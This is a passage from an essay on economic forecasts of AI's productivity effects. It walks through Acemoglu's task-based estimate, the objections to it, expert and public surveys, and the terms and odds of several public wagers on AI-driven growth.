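The best-known forecast of a small effect comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), in which the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, without relying on analogies, how much AI would raise American total factor productivity over ten years. He reasoned that when some tasks become cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them.

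| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of work that AI could affect | 19.9% |
| Part of that work where AI would be worth its cost within ten years | 23% |
| Share of work that AI does affect (19.9% × 23%) | 4.6% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% |
| Saving on all costs, as labour is only just over half of them | 14.4% |
| Rise in productivity (4.6% × 14.4%) | 0.66% |

The 27 percent is the average from two studies, one of writing tasks and one of customer support. Acemoglu expected AI to save less on harder tasks, where it is less clear what a good result looks like, so he lowered his estimate to about 0.53 percent.

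A gain of 0.66 percent in a decade is small, but it is about what Fogel found for carrying farm goods by rail between regions. Relative to the economy, it is also more than ten times the gain that Hansen and Wingender found for GM crops. So even this estimate puts AI above GM crops, one of Lalartu's two examples, within ten years.

Most of the replies dispute the inputs. If AI were worth its cost for all the work it could affect, the same formula would give about 2.9 percent (19.9% × 14.4%). If it also saved twice as much on each task, the result would be 5.7 percent. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method with inputs from other studies and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra growth a year. The bottom of that range matches Acemoglu's result, but their central estimate of 0.68 points a year adds up to about 7 percent over a decade. In 2025 the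 Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would raise output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and nearly 3 percent by 2055.

The panel's forecasts also imply a larger gain than Acemoglu's. In 2025, the median expert expected people to use generative AI in 18 percent of American working hours by 2030. If AI made them a quarter more productive in those hours, as the 2024 survey of American adults implied, output per hour would rise by about 4.5 percent (18% × 25%). That estimate is probably too high, because the first people to adopt a tool are often those with the most to gain from it.

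Another objection is that Acemoglu's calculation covers only savings on existing tasks. It leaves out new products and faster scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. Steam's largest effects came from railways and steamships rather than from cheaper pumping, so this omission could be serious over a longer period. His inputs also describe the AI of 2023, and the share of work AI can affect has grown since.

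A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about economic growth under different rates of AI progress. Klement reported the results in an investment newsletter, *How fast is AI going to develop?* All four groups expected almost no extra growth if AI progressed slowly, and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year over the next five years if it progressed moderately. Even with rapid progress, only the AI specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4 percent a year.

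Klement concluded that AI's economic impact would be moderate at best. That may be right for the next five years, but adding 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth would be more than steam did for Britain in the sixty years after Watt's patent. Someone could therefore agree with Karger's respondents about growth before 2031 and with the expert panel that AI will probably be at least a technology of the century.

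### Betting on a normal economy

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. DeBoer used economic statistics because, he said in a passage Kling quoted in *AI and the Economy*, vague terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly".

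For deBoer to win, all 17 conditions he listed must be true on 14 February 2029. The table shows some of them, as given in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*

| Measure | What counts as "normal" |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | No more than 18% |
| GDP, after inflation | Between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026 |
| Growth in labour productivity | No more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years |
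| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% lower and 225% higher |
| Jobs in any one official occupational category | Less than 50% lost |
| Jobs in professional and business services | No more than 35% lost |
| Income share of the top 1% | Below 35% |

These limits are far too wide to test whether AI's effect is modest. Productivity could grow by 6 percent a year for three years, a total of 19 percent, and deBoer would still win. Productivity in American factories grew more slowly than that in the 1920s, so the economy could still count as "normal" under these terms even if AI did as much for all of it as electric motors did for those factories.

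DeBoer could also lose the bet without an AI revolution. A war or financial crisis might push unemployment above 18 percent, and one small occupation could lose half its jobs while most others hardly changed. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, weren't sure whether "category" meant a broad group of jobs or a single occupation such as translators. Manifold also had a separate market on each condition. The market on job categories showed a 71 percent chance that the condition would hold, while a commenter on Manifold put the individual conditions at around 90 percent. Zeshen agreed with deBoer about every condition except the one on job categories.

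If each of the 17 conditions independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, deBoer would have a 17 percent chance of winning (0.9¹⁷ ≈ 0.17). Manifold's traders gave him 61 percent in February 2026. The difference makes sense if the conditions would mostly fail together, as they would in a depression or an AI-driven boom.

Three years is also too short to test Alexander's forecast. Alexander (2026), *My AI Opinions*, gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. The wager would end five years before his 50 percent date.

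A bet from August 2026 has a later deadline and a single condition. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) set the philosopher William MacAskill and two others against the economist Benjamin Moll and one other. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. Measuring from the peak means that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is

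60,000 ÷ (60,000 + 240,000) = 20%

Presumably MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher than that and Moll's thinks it is lower. But Moll would win whether AI added 10 percent to output in a year or nothing at all, so his winning would rule out only the most extreme outcome.

The economist Bryan Caplan has a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that AI will not have changed the world economy dramatically by the end of 2044. But Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. He expects AI to reach level 8 on Silver's scale and is betting only that the change will be slow.

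A bet on whether AI's effect will be as modest as the MRI scanner's would need much narrower limits, and official statistics may not be precise enough to settle it. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, while American productivity growth has often changed by more than one point from one decade to the next for other reasons. The two sides would also have to agree on how fast the economy would have grown without AI, and economists still disagree about how fast it would have grown without the internet.
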